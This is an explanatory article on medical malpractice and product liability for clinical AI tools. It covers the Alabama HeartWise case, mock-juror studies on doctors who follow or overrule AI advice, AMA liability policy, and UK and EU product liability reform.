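
Routine use of an AI tool doesn't by itself mean that a competent doctor must follow its output. In England, for instance, NICE requires a professional to review the output of stroke software. A court would therefore probably ask whether the doctor opened the scan, considered the software's known flaws or called someone who could read the scan, all of which an expert witness can judge.

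The grid suits chemotherapy better than stroke. A clot alert doesn't recommend an unusual treatment, and checking it is ordinary care, so a doctor who ignores a correct alert without checking it already risks liability. In chemotherapy, a program may propose a dose or regimen that no guideline supports, which puts the oncologist in the lower half of the grid.

Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that Price and colleagues also advised doctors on how to influence the law. They told doctors to learn when an algorithm applies and how much confidence it deserves, and to press professional organisations to evaluate algorithms for their field. Such evaluations could give courts better evidence than hired experts' opinions of what a competent doctor would have done.

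### The Alabama heart-screening case

In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (published on Justia), one of the few court decisions about harm after computerised screening. The software applied screening protocols to test results. The case raised much the same questions about who had to check what as an AI system would, though the judgment doesn't describe the software as a neural network.

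Josh Sampson was 29 when he visited the Isaac Health clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under a licence from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas. Clinic staff sent the measurements to HeartWise, where employees typed them into a program that labelled each result normal or abnormal.

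No doctor evaluated the data before the report went back to the clinic. A clinic doctor read Josh's heart tracing and reviewed the report, but he testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images before Josh died. The report listed the ultrasound measurements as normal. According to Josh's mother, a nurse practitioner effectively gave him "a clean bill of health". Seventeen days later he collapsed and died. An autopsy attributed his death to an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition that thickens the heart muscle.

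His widow sued for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud. The trial judge threw out all her allegations without a trial. The Supreme Court restored some of them:

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Restored | Rejected |
| Its two doctors | Restored | Not alleged |
| HeartWise | Rejected | Restored |

The Court restored the negligence allegations against the clinic and its doctors because these defendants had never asked the judge to dismiss the allegations, so the widow had had no chance to defend them. The ruling was procedural and doesn't establish whether the clinic's care was good or bad.

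HeartWise argued that the widow was trying to hold it to a duty that only the clinic and its doctors owed. Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, but this account omits the fraud allegation against HeartWise. The company's brochure promised that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and Josh's mother testified that the family had probably looked at its website together. The Court found substantial evidence that Josh had reasonably relied on what HeartWise said about its program. The fraud allegation against the clinic failed because there wasn't substantial evidence that Josh would have acted differently without the HeartWise material in the clinic's waiting room.

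In court, HeartWise called its product a screening program, not a diagnostic one. The case suggests that the common defense that software only informs doctors may help a company against a negligence claim, but not if its advertising promises patients more. However, the ruling binds only Alabama's courts, and the Court decided which allegations could continue, not whether anyone was liable.

### How mock jurors treat a doctor who overruled the AI

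Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein, who studies radiology at Brown University, and his colleagues published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. One case involved bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other involved a chest abnormality in a patient who died because treatment was delayed.

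The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In two others, the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the remaining two it had found it. For each of these pairs, one version included the AI's error rate. Four of the results for the brain bleed were:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
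| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the fifth version, the AI had found the bleed and jurors learned how often its positive findings were wrong. Axios reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) that jurors sided with the patient less often when they knew this error rate. Without it, according to the article, 72.9% sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the missed cancer case.

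Compared with having no AI, the radiologist did about 17 points worse when the AI had found the bleed and only about 6 points better when it had missed it. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that never makes mistakes.

Error rates give jurors a good reason to reconsider. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, half the alerts were false, so a radiologist who overruled one might well have been right. The software was far more reliable when it raised no alert, so an abnormality that both the software and the radiologist missed was probably hard to see.

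A court should normally let jurors hear these figures. Jurors know that the AI was right this time, but the radiologist had to decide without knowing that. The figures should come from similar scans, though, because a low error rate across all patients is weak evidence of how accurately the AI reads a blurred image.

Bernstein's group then tested whether the order of work matters. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports on their study in *Nature Health*. According to Penn State, the study used the same brain-bleed case as the earlier one. All 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the scan, the radiologist had found no bleed, and the patient had then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse.

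In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the flag, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then with its result, and reached the same conclusion both times. In that version, 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient, close to the share in the earlier study when no AI was involved.

The second reading made the radiologist look more careful, but the patient suffered the same injury. In the experiments on automation bias, committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did little to improve doctors' accuracy. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading for legal protection without making patients safer. Double reading would also take time when a patient is having a stroke. The study didn't test whether it helps a radiologist when the AI also misses something.

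These participants answered questions online without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors, so the percentages can't predict a real verdict. The percentages could still matter outside the courtroom because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, many malpractice claims end in a settlement, and lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

### Mock verdicts on chemotherapy doses

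In 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested the predictions of Price, Gerke and Cohen. They recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed responses from about 1,360. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

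Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors from four German university hospitals. They included the doctors because German courts rely on medical experts. A higher score means the doctor's decision seemed more reasonable.

| AI advised | Doctor gave | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
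|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, the same dose scored 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the AI had advised against it, whether the dose was standard (5.77 versus 4.55) or unusual (5.09 versus 3.87). With the same AI advice, the standard dose scored only 0.68 points higher than the unusual one. The public thus gave more weight to the AI's advice than to standard practice, whereas the AI's advice has no weight in the grid.

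The American results from 2023 follow the same pattern, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points and standard practice 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues reasonably call this a replication, although the effect of the AI's advice was about a third of its earlier size, which makes any prediction about real trials less certain. The studies recruited people through different companies, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion.

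When the AI recommended the unusual dose in the later study, none of the three groups clearly preferred either a doctor who followed the advice or one who rejected it. German doctors were more lenient overall, and they rated following the AI about equally highly whether its advice was standard or not. However, doctors at university hospitals may not judge as court-appointed experts would.

The unusual dose in the 2020 experiment was five times the standard one. In a real trial, an oncologist would tell the jury what such a dose can do to a patient, and that testimony might influence jurors far more than the AI's advice. Participants in the experiments were also told that the hospital already used the AI, so the results can't show whether a hospital should buy one.

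Together with Bernstein's results, these experiments suggest that doctors have a legal reason to agree with AI, particularly when its advice is standard. That could strengthen automation bias. An oncologist who knows that her patient's heart is weak should reject a harmful recommendation even if following it would be easier to defend. Her best protection is to write down the reason at the time.

### What doctors want from the law

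Physicians surveyed for the American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI. 81% of them use AI in their work, mostly to summarise research and write notes. In an older survey of European radiologists, which *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

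In October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief on liability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. In the AMA's view, doctors can't be the patient's only safeguard when they don't control how companies develop AI or how hospitals use it.

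On November 9, the AMA's House of Delegates went further and adopted a policy on what new laws should contain. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* and Bettelheim describe its main demands:

- A vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when its defective AI harms a patient, and physicians who used the product as intended should not be.
- Physicians should also have protection when they choose not to use an AI or not to follow its recommendation.
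- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require the use of a particular AI should answer for harmful errors that result.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance.

The demand about compulsory software is the easiest to defend, because a hospital that orders its doctors to use a program has chosen it, can test it and can negotiate with its maker. The insurance requirement would also help patients, because winning a claim against a small company is worth little if the company can't pay. But it would raise costs, and insurers may find it hard to price a risk with so few past claims.

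Protecting doctors from liability whether they follow or reject AI could leave some patients with nobody to sue. Suppose a clot detector correctly flags a blocked artery, and a doctor dismisses the alert without opening the scan. The software wasn't defective, so the patient has no claim against its maker. If a law protected the doctor simply because she declined to follow the AI, the patient would have no claim against her either. Under a fairer law, disagreeing with AI wouldn't be negligence in itself, and the court would decide whether the doctor disagreed for a good reason.

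A similar gap exists when a doctor follows the software. If the software misses one clot in ten, as its maker said it would, a court may decide that a missed clot does not show a defect. The patient must then show that the doctor or hospital relied on the software carelessly, but a broad liability shield would block that claim. Even if the software is defective, the patient would have to bring a technical case against its maker instead of an ordinary malpractice claim.

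The American Medical Association (AMA) also represents the physicians whose liability the policy would reduce. In an earlier response to the White House, it said it wanted liability "appropriately apportioned" and limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. Those two aims can conflict, because in some cases, such as that of the oncologist who never asked about the lymphoma, the physician should bear the largest share.

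The AMA's October framework on AI that performs clinical functions contains a better principle. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability based on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This would place most of the liability for the missed occlusion on the hospital, and most of the liability in the lymphoma case on the oncologist. It would also make lawsuits longer, because a court would have to examine each participant's role.

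### Where hospitals and companies stand

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well the software performs. They argue that its flaws are hard to identify because so many systems are black boxes, as Bettelheim reports. The reason for an error may be hard to find, but a hospital can measure how often errors happen by comparing alerts with radiologists' later findings, without knowing the model's weights. The developer would need the hospital's patient records to do the same.

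AdvaMed, the American trade association for medical device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Light regulation makes sense for low-risk software, but a clot detector isn't low-risk. If hospitals leave the monitoring to companies and companies do as little as possible, nobody will have measured whether a product became less accurate, and patients will have trouble proving that it did.

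### Britain's gap in product liability

Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, proposed a different change in a June 2026 paper. It wants the UK to extend the Consumer Protection Act to standalone software, which the Act does not currently cover. Mondaq reports that the organisation is worried about software that recommends treatments, triages patients or writes medical notes.

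Bringing software under the Act would help patients who can show that the software was defective but not that the developer was careless. Suppose an update makes a clot detector much less accurate on one type of scanner, even though the developer ran every reasonable test. A patient harmed as a result would probably lose a negligence claim against the developer, but might win under strict liability. Hospitals could also benefit, because they would have a clearer basis for recovering some of the compensation they pay.

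According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, keeping negligence has the advantage of letting a court decide, case by case, who owed the patient a duty, what standard each party had to meet and whether the breach caused the harm. Strict liability looks mainly at the product. A Mondaq article warns against using it to put all the blame on the manufacturer.

That is a good reason to keep negligence, but Parliament could add product liability alongside it. A patient with a faulty pacemaker can already sue both the manufacturer and a careless surgeon. The more serious limit is that a known error rate may not count as a defect, so Medical Protection's reform could help fewer patients than its supporters might hope. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review product liability.

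### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it inside a device or provides it online. EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, so a patient harmed by older software may still depend on the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

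The new directive keeps strict liability for defects but makes them easier to prove. A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove that the AI was defective or that the defect caused the injury. If the patient shows that this is likely, the court must presume it. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions.

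In a stroke case, a patient might obtain records showing that the detector found only 70% of clots on his hospital's scanner, although the company advertised 90%. That would be good evidence of a defect. If the records confirmed 90%, the directive would help him much less, because he would still have to show that people were entitled to expect a safer product. He would also have to link the defect to his disability, and the presumption of causation applies only if that link is already likely.

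A company can be liable if an update under its control makes its software dangerous, even if the software was safe when first sold. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update that safety required. But it can generally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Countries may restrict this defence, so patients' rights could still vary across the EU.

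The directive covers manufacturers and some other companies in the supply chain, not a doctor's negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In January 2025, *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* still described the liability proposals as expected to work alongside the AI Act. The following month the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

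A patient who blames a European hospital for using good software badly depends on national negligence law. Few countries have adapted that law to AI. When the World Health Organization's European office surveyed 50 countries, only four reported having liability standards for AI in health care.
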